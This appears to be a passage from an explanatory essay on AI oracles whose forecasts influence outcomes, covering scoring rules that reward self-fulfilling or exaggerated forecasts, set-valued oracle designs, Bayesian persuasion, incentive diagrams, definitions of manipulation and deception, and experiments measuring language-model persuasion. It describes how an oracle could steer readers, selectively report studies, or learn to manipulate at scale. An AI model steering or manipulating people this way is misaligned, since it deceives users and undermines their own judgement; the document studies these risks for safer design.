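This formula replaces the fixed probability in the rain forecast formula with f(p), so the forecast now affects both the loss from uncertainty (the first term) and the penalty for misreporting.

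| Announced p | True probability f(p) | Loss from uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected score of any forecast. Announcing 1 adds 0.04 to the oracle's expected loss, because the event is only 80 per cent likely, but reduces the loss from uncertainty by 0.09. In terms of the earlier split between accuracy and influence, moving from 0.5 to 1 worsens the oracle's score by 0.25 through accuracy and improves it by 0.30 through influence.

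In 1956 McCarthy, an early writer on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that predictions do not influence the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes the passage.

When a forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome, optimising its score produces exaggeration instead of false certainty. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their numbers, the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.25 × (p − 0.5), where p is the forecast probability of heads. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the probability it produces, is about 0.63. The best-scoring forecast is 0.70, which makes the probability of heads 0.65. Its expected loss is only about 0.002 lower, but a process that optimises the score precisely enough will find it.

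### Choosing between correct forecasts

An oracle restricted to self-consistent forecasts could still steer if there were more than one to choose from. A self-consistent forecast p has no penalty for misreporting, so its expected loss is p(1 − p). If 0.5 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, the expected loss is 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.09 for announcing 0.9. Either forecast would be true once announced, but the oracle scores better by announcing the one that makes the world more predictable, whether or not people want the event to happen.

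Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and its self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule these cost 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The rule therefore disfavours the uncertain middle forecast and is indifferent between a probable run and a probable escape. If the AI can also misreport, the tie disappears. Announcing that a run is certain makes it about 95 per cent likely and costs 0.054, whereas the best forecast at the low end, about 0.03, costs 0.078. The best-scoring forecast is therefore the one that ruins the bank. A different curve could have favoured the bank's survival, but the rule itself gives no weight to what happens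 to the depositors.

### What training settles on

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model can be best. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is scored on the data its own release produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the first model's release produces. For a single probability scored by the quadratic rule, the stable forecast is the self-consistent one. In the first example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

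Ordinary retraining leads towards stability. An oracle that starts by announcing 0 sees the event happen 20 per cent of the time, so its operators retrain it to announce 0.2. The event then happens 32 per cent of the time, and later rounds give 0.392, 0.435 and eventually 0.5. Each round shrinks the remaining error to 0.6 of its previous size. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way whenever

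ε < γ / β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For the quadratic rule the threshold is 1, so any slope of f below 1 is enough for retraining to settle. If any one of the assumptions behind this result fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, where regret is how much worse the algorithm did than the best single model would have done on the same data.

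A stable model can still score badly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss varies between outcomes. This bound is useful when influence is weak, but in the first example it is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out little, and the actual distance is 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the worst-scoring model whenever ε is between half the threshold and the threshold. For the quadratic rule, that range is 0.5 to 1, which explains why the honest forecast did so badly with a slope of 0.6.

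Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when f has jumps. The algorithm can choose its forecast at random. In the perverse traffic jam example, it can announce slightly less than 0.5 half the time and slightly more the other half, and jams will then occur on half of all days. This is a weak kind of correctness, because anyone who saw the day's forecast could work out whether there would be a jam. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every such statistical check and still have the worst possible score, as the forecast of 0.5 does in the first example.

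He regards this as a flaw in using calibration (agreement between forecasts and frequencies) as a goal, because a predictor can improve its calibration by steering events. Steering may be reasonable for a health service that makes predictions to prevent disease. But if an oracle's designers hoped it would only inform people, a better score is no evidence that the system is more honest.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

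Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether some other proper scoring rule could make honest forecasts score best. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast can fail to score best, even when it is the only one and forecasts influence the outcome weakly enough for retraining to converge. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

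They then limit how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, their bound is

|p − f(p)| ≤ α × |p − 0.5|

where α is the steepest slope of the reaction function. In the coin example α is 0.25 and the best forecast is 0.70, so the bound is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, exactly the gap between 0.70 and 0.65. Since p can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the error is never larger than half the slope. That is reassuring only if readers hardly react to the oracle.

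Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions over five outcomes. They found the best forecast under the quadratic rule for 948 of them and stopped the other 52 computations because they took too long. On average, the best forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. These are toy reactions, many of them probably stronger than a typical public response, so the figures illustrate what can happen and are not estimates for any real oracle.

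With only two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as desired by using a rule whose penalties grow exponentially, but such a rule creates very uneven incentives. With a slope of 0.6 and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula from Oesterheld and colleagues penalizes the same small misreport over a thousand times more heavily near a probability of 2/3 than near 1/2. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in the other. They prove that every rule achieving this accuracy has the same kind of imbalance. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a certain level, which grows in proportion to the influence when the influence is weak.

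*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model assumes a particular form of influence and adds audits. Even a rule that guaranteed nearly honest answers would leave the oracle several such answers to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues note that with two outcomes, the score would favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent probability.

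They suggest changing the optimisation. The system holds the predicted reaction fixed, finds the most accurate forecast for it, and repeats, instead of looking for the forecast p that scores best after readers react. If the process settles, it reaches a self-consistent forecast that depends on where the process began, not on which forecast scores best. They also mention using an honest oracle only for questions with a single, desirable self-consistent answer, which requires someone to know the reaction function well enough to recognise such questions.

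### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

Armstrong illustrated the danger in 2019 with the example of a perverse donor. The donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give anything from nothing to £2 million, but first asks the charity to predict the amount. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor gives £1 less. The only correct prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than that, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor gives £1 more instead, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The size of the original cheque makes no difference, and an adjustment of a penny would have the same effect.

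This happens because the donor's reaction function is very close to the diagonal and almost parallel to it, so a tiny change in either line moves the crossing point a long way. For f(p) = c + sp, the crossing is at c/(1 − s). If s is 0.99, raising c by 0.001 moves the self-consistent forecast by 0.1. When readers largely do what a forecast suggests, the self-consistent forecast may therefore reveal little about what would have happened without a forecast.

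Armstrong accepted that real donors are much less sensitive to predictions. He worried more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a firm that makes $100,000 a year asks an oracle to predict next year's profit. A forecast of zero may persuade the owner to close the firm, which would make the forecast true. A forecast of $10 million may persuade the owner to cancel every safe project and stake everything on the one gamble that could earn that much. In his most extreme case, the digits of the forecast spell out a suggestion to build a superintelligence, which then earns the predicted profit.

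These examples show that terrible self-consistent forecasts can exist, whatever the oracle's objective. Whether an oracle would announce one depends on how it arrives at its answers. An oracle that estimated what the donation would be if no prediction were made would predict £1 million, and would be wrong by £1. An oracle retrained after each donation would eventually predict £0, but only after about a million donations. To find the coded message, an oracle would have to search through possible announcements and model the effects of each. Armstrong feared that an oracle could gradually learn to influence people through the small effects of its ordinary forecasts, and later use what it had learned on a larger scale.

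In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, staff at a fictional company argue over whether a machine trained to predict accurately has any incentive to manipulate its users. One view is that minimising prediction error favours self-fulfilling forecasts. The opposing view is that training only corrects each forecast towards what happened, so it never rewards the machine for changing the outcome.

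Which view is right depends on the training method. If developers test many versions of a machine in the world of the first example and keep the one with the best score, it will be one that announces 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning on the score has the same tendency. If they instead adjust each forecast towards the observed outcome and treat that outcome as given, the machine moves to 0.5, even though its score gets worse on the way. In the bank example, the same kind of correction leads to 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the starting point, without comparing how well the two would score. Correcting errors can therefore produce self-fulfilling forecasts, but a preference among them requires some form of selection by score.

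A machine trained only by correction could still contain a part that plans ahead. The parable raises this possibility by comparing the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making their own bets come true. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a market's forecasts stay close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight, so in their model the danger comes from traders with enough weight to move the forecast by themselves.

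The machine also doesn't need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to the parable, describes a predictor whose only information about itself is that its predictions always seem to come true. It could treat its own draft forecast as evidence about the future, then predict whatever events would lead to that outcome. Its designers might be able to prevent this by stopping it from using its own outputs as evidence.

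### Reporting a set so that the oracle has nothing to choose

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that an oracle should be allowed to influence people, since they consult it in order to act on its answers. He objects to the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to use that freedom for its own ends. He also rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because somebody will. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion.

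His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how hard she works and how much they invest. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different announcement would move her actual chances away from it. An oracle that picks one of the three is making a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

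Let C be the set of probabilities the oracle reports, and let f(C) be the probability of success once people have read it. Requiring only that f(C) be a member of C is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information. The requirement also does not cover what happens if someone told "0.1 or 0.9" decides to believe 0.9 and acts on that.

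Heitzig therefore requires the report to be correct under every such reading:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

Whatever part of the answer readers adopt, the reported set must contain the resulting probability. Every number in the set must also be one that would result from readers adopting some part of the answer, so the oracle cannot add extra numbers. The empty set counts as a subset, so every acceptable report must include the baseline f of the empty set, which is the probability if the oracle declines to answer.

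To prove that such a set exists, Heitzig defines F(C) as the collection of reactions to all the subsets of C. Adding numbers to C can only add subsets, so it never removes anything from F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any rule with this property leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of those sets lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set, which can't be empty because it contains the baseline. If the answer has no influence on the event, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast. Unlike the 1954 proofs, this one doesn't require f to be continuous.

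To compute the set, the oracle starts with an empty set and adds the baseline. It then works out how people would react to every subset of what it has so far, adds the resulting probabilities, and repeats. The process may approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig also includes limit points. If f is continuous, the result is the smallest acceptable set that includes its limit points. For practical use, he rounds the answers outwards to a finite grid. This guarantees that the calculation ends, and rounding outwards never makes the answer look more precise than it is.

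Heitzig works through the start-up example with a baseline of 0.4, assuming that ambiguity pulls the founder back towards it. The smallest set contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40, so it includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The calculation never reaches the optimistic outcomes because the baseline is below 0.8, the threshold that separates them from the pessimistic ones. His alternative "even-handed" version starts with the baseline and every self-consistent number, and gives the full interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

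The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Let g(p) be the reaction to announcing the single number p. Heitzig assumes that g is continuous and never decreases, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The smallest acceptable interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting it. If g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and the baseline is 0.3, the answer is the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. The founder's reaction to ambiguity violates the last assumption. Otherwise, her answer would be the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

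The construction removes the oracle's choice, but the answer can still do harm. In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 40 per cent chance if the oracle gives no answer. Putting the smallest set into his formula for the founder's reaction lowers that chance to about 22 per cent. The even-handed answer leaves it at about 41 per cent, but its range of 0.10 to 0.90 is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The designers would decide in advance, where others can inspect the decision, which is an improvement on leaving it to the oracle.

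The proposal also depends on knowing f for sets that the oracle never announces. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict reactions to hypothetical reports, scoring it only on accuracy. A separate search would then compute the set, without passing any training signal back to the network. But only reactions to the report that people actually receive can be observed. If the network is wrong about the others, the search will compute the wrong set, and later outcomes may not expose the error. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and the preprint tests the method only on invented reaction functions.

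## How informing people differs from steering them

Heitzig's set-valued report leaves the oracle nothing to choose, yet in his example it still lowers the start-up's chance of success. A designer can't hope to remove all influence of that kind, and shouldn't want to. A flood warning that left everyone at home would be a failure. The designer needs a way to tell influence that comes from informing people apart from influence that comes from steering them. There are three natural candidates:

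- The truth test: an answer informs if it is true.
- The selection test: an answer informs if the system did not choose it for its effects on the reader.
- The judgement test: an answer informs if it changes what readers do only by improving their own judgement.

An answer that fails the selection test is steering by definition. If it also fails the judgement test, it is manipulation, meaning it steers the reader in a way they would object to if they noticed it.

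### Steering with true statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who steers a judge without lying. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

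Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Let x be the share of innocent defendants that it incriminates. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

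0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the largest x the prosecutor can use is 3/7. The test then incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting each of them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

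No other investigation can make conviction more likely. A rational judge's belief in guilt is 0.3 before the investigation, so her expected belief after it must also be 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability c, her expected belief is at least 0.5c. Since 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, c can't exceed 0.6.

Out of every hundred defendants, the judge reaches 70 correct verdicts, convicting 30 who are guilty and acquitting 40 who are innocent. She would also have got 70 right by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. An investigation that revealed the truth would have let her get all 100 right. The prosecutor's evidence is accurate, but he has designed it so that it doesn't help her reach more correct verdicts.

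His advantage comes from the judge's threshold. If his payoff rose in a straight line with her belief, no test design would help him, because her average belief can't move from 0.3. An oracle rewarded in proportion to a rational reader's confidence would also gain nothing from designing what it reveals, but one rewarded whenever the reader buys, votes or clicks could gain a lot. The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes beforehand. If only 20 per cent of defendants were guilty, the same test would raise her belief to about 0.37 and she would convict nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge, but a chatbot often has some of it from a user's earlier messages.

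An oracle can also steer people by easier methods than the prosecutor's. He can't hide a result once he has it, and the judge knows how he gathered the evidence. An oracle that summarises research can leave things out, and its readers rarely know how it chose what to include. Suppose there are ten studies of a drug, and each favourable result doubles the odds that the drug works while each unfavourable one halves them. If five are favourable and five unfavourable, a reader who began with even odds should still have even odds. A reader who hears only about the five favourable studies, and doesn't suspect selection, arrives at odds of 32 to 1 that the drug works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

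Wording can affect people's decisions even when the content stays the same. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 people to decide whether to alter US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one of two chatbots that framed the issue around particular values. Although the researchers controlled the content, people who talked to the value-framed chatbots made significantly different budget choices. The study covers only one policy question, so it does not show how often framing has this effect.

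The truth test also fails in the other direction, because a false answer does not necessarily steer anyone. A language model may repeat a misconception simply because it was common in its training text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes such a model from one that favours a false statement for its expected misleading effect. Better training data could correct the first model, but might only lead the second to mislead by choosing which facts to report.

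### Incentives as paths from answer to reward

The selection test depends on why a system gives an answer, which nobody can determine from the answer alone. We can make the test precise by looking at what the system's training rewards. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) do this with a graph in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. One node stands for the system's decision, another for the utility or reward it optimises, and the rest for relevant facts about the world. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second.

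For an oracle that forecasts a bank failure and earns a score for accuracy, one path through the graph is

answer → depositors' beliefs → withdrawals → bank failure → score

A second arrow runs straight from the answer to the score, because the scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome. In the graph for a rain forecast, the answer still has an arrow to people's beliefs, and their beliefs have an arrow to what they wear, but no arrow leads from there to the rain or the score. If users rate the answers, the graph has the path

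answer → user's beliefs → click → reward

and everything the system earns passes through the user's mind.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduces the "instrumental control incentive". Roughly, a system has this incentive over a variable X if its expected score would change when X alone took the value a different answer would have given it. The paper's graphical criterion is that a graph allows the incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Such a chain doesn't guarantee the incentive, because each arrow marks a possible effect, which may be zero.

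On this account, an oracle has no incentive to control its readers' beliefs if it can gain nothing by changing them. Even without that incentive, its answers can change what people believe, and it may have a detailed model of their beliefs.

Sometimes designers can't remove the path from the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove it from the training objective instead. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if its good states are hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. During training, they score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

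For an oracle, let Z(a) be what readers believe after answer a, and Z(d) what they believe after a default answer d, which could be no answer at all. Ordinary training looks for the answer a with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z(a))

and path-specific training looks for the one with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z(d))

The choice of a has no effect on Z(d), so the system can't raise its score by changing beliefs. If answers affect the world only through beliefs, the influence term in the earlier split between accuracy and influence is also zero, because training evaluates every answer against the same distribution of outcomes.

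The earlier example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, shows the drawback. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.3 if the oracle stays silent, which is the default. The path-specific score is then highest for a forecast of 0.3, but once people read that forecast, the probability rises to 0.38. The oracle has no reason to push the event either way, but its forecast is slightly too low for the world in which people read it.

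Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path, while an agent trained as though the person will stay where they are takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path. It responds to where the person is without having an incentive to move them. Similarly, an oracle might suit an explanation to what a reader already believes without having an incentive to change their politics.

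To use the method, designers must estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that the designers trust, writing a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing it in its current state. Experiments can identify the necessary effects only when there is a single time step. With more steps, designers need a simulator or extra assumptions, which is one reason to prefer an oracle that answers one question and then stops.

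Their other experiment used a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. When trained in the ordinary way, the system shifted users towards more predictable tastes. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed but didn't stop this drift, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing a system's incentive to influence the delicate part makes it safe only if that part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it.

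Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. There is some evidence against this. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) says this can happen even when the question is neutral and the facts are accurate. An oracle could therefore influence politics without having any incentive to, and a path-specific objective would give it no reason to avoid doing so.

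Many helpful answers also fail the selection test. Carroll and colleagues discuss software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. Its reward depends on changing what students believe, and removing that dependence would make it useless. A doctor who tries three explanations until the patient understands one also chooses words for their effect. Designers can avoid this dependence by scoring an oracle only on whether its answer matches a fact, but that score doesn't reward the oracle for making its answers understandable.

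### What makes influence manipulative

The mathematics software seems harmless because of how it changes its users. The judgement test is meant to distinguish that kind of change from steering, but applying it requires an account of which kinds of influence bypass a person's judgement. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation, so they examined four ingredients in existing definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

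A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. But it can manipulate people without that incentive, by chance or by copying manipulative writing, and it may have the incentive and never learn to act on it. The concept of intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. One approach they discuss comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This is a more formal version of the earlier proposal to vary what the reader will do and see whether the answer changes. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure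 intent in a language model. But if a definition of manipulation leaves intent out, a single harmful, covert action that a system tries at random during training may count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They regard influence as persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if people know about it but don't assent. It is hard to decide how much people must know for influence not to count as covert. Hardly anyone understands how a recommendation system works, so under a strict standard almost everything it does would be covert. Under a loose standard, a system could avoid being covert just by announcing at the start that it may try to influence you.

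Harm is the element of manipulation that people care about most, and it is the hardest to define without taking sides. The default option on an organ-donation form affects how many people register because changing it takes effort, so it bypasses deliberation for what many would call a good end. Graphic warnings about smoking give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. One proposal is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. But people's beliefs and tastes change anyway, so someone has to judge how they would have changed without the system. Designers of impact measures face the same problem when they choose a baseline.

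Deception is narrower, because it involves a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates a formal definition from earlier work. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three things hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. S intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome gives S enough reason to choose its policy over another. Researchers can therefore apply the definition without looking inside either agent. The definition also covers true statements that mislead. The traveller who stays at home has a false belief about the danger of flying,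 even though every crash in the story happened.

*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without requiring intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if the signal systematically induces false beliefs that differ from the sender's own and change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. An auditor can look for this pattern in a system's outputs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, but argues that they are too coarse to explain why a model chose an answer. The behavioural definition is enough for an auditor deciding whether to withdraw a product, but a designer who wants to know whether further training will make the problem worse needs to know why the model chose its answer.

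The prosecutor avoids finding out what the judge needs to know, but he doesn't deceive her on either definition. After an incriminating result, she correctly believes that the probability of guilt is 0.5. He also does nothing covertly, since she knows how he designed the investigation and why, and he doesn't withhold any facts he knows.

Whether he passes the judgement test therefore depends on what his choice of investigation is compared with. The judge is no worse off than she would be with no investigation, and every conviction follows from her own reasoning about true evidence. But for every hundred defendants, his choice sends to prison 30 innocent people who would have gone free under the investigation she would have ordered herself. An oracle has the same power if it decides which data to consult, which hypotheses to examine or where to stop looking. A judgement test that only compares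 the oracle's answer with silence would not detect this power.

| Case | Is it true? | Did the system or person choose it for its effect? | Does it work by improving the reader's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a common misconception | No | No | No |
| The prosecutor reports his investigation | Yes | Yes | Depends on the comparison |
| Someone mentions real crashes to keep a traveller at home | Yes | Yes | No |
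| A doctor rewords an explanation until the patient understands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neutral, accurate history summary shifts a reader's politics | Yes | No | Unclear |

The judgement test fits ordinary intuitions best but is the hardest to turn into a training objective, because somebody has to decide what counts as better judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people. For example, Meta could ask Facebook users how much time they want to spend on the site next month and take their answers into account when recommending content. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues warn that a platform's interests may conflict with its users' wishes. For an oracle, asking beforehand is safer, because a system that is good at changing people's minds may also change whether they approve.

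### How persuasive language models are when told to persuade

Large experiments now measure how much talking with an AI system changes people's opinions, and they bear on all three tests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a given position using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

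Supplying facts and evidence was the most successful strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories, reframing the issue in moral terms and other techniques from psychology did less well. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the first experiment.

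The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 per cent as accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. In one experiment, the figures for GPT-4.5 were 56 and 70 per cent.

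One part of the study closely resembles the selection test. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, selecting replies this way made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though the system was not rewarded for making false claims. With commercial models, the gain in persuasiveness was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

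However, the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information in one condition, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Filtering out every false claim would probably have preserved much of the effect, which is further reason to doubt that the truth test can detect steering.

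A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human. Three used ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

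| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had studied their own transcripts and seen what the AI would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that limiting how much an oracle can write reduces its influence. It doesn't remove that influence,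 since the coached debaters, whom the limited AI matched, still moved opinions by nearly ten points.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The stakes were tiny, and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Opinions on policy had also mostly reverted five to ten months after the conversation, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of frequent conversations with the same system would add up or fade in the same way.

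The 2026 experiments also expose a weakness in any judgement test that relies on readers' own reports. Whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Some participants may well have ended up better informed, but they had no good way to tell whether they had.

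### Steering that nobody asked for

In both sets of experiments, the models were told to persuade. The results show that a system could change people's opinions substantially if its answers were selected for that purpose. They don't show whether a system asked only for information would do this without being told to, the way models trained on users' ratings learned to flatter.

Poungpeth (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five language models in everyday conversations where persuasion wasn't necessarily called for. The models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of them, relying mainly on logic and quantitative evidence. But good informative answers also give reasons and figures. The audit classified what the answers contained, so it can't show whether that content was selected for its effect on the reader. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the answers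 depend on how the reader is expected to react, as in the test described earlier.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) studied when models start persuading people without being asked. Adjusting a model's internal activations towards certain personality traits did not reliably have this effect, but further training on examples of those traits did. Training a model to persuade people on harmless topics could also make it more inclined to persuade them on controversial and harmful ones. Fine-tuning an oracle to sell a company's subscriptions might therefore change how the oracle answers questions about vaccines or elections, even if the sales examples mentioned neither.

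## How impact measures are defined and where they fail

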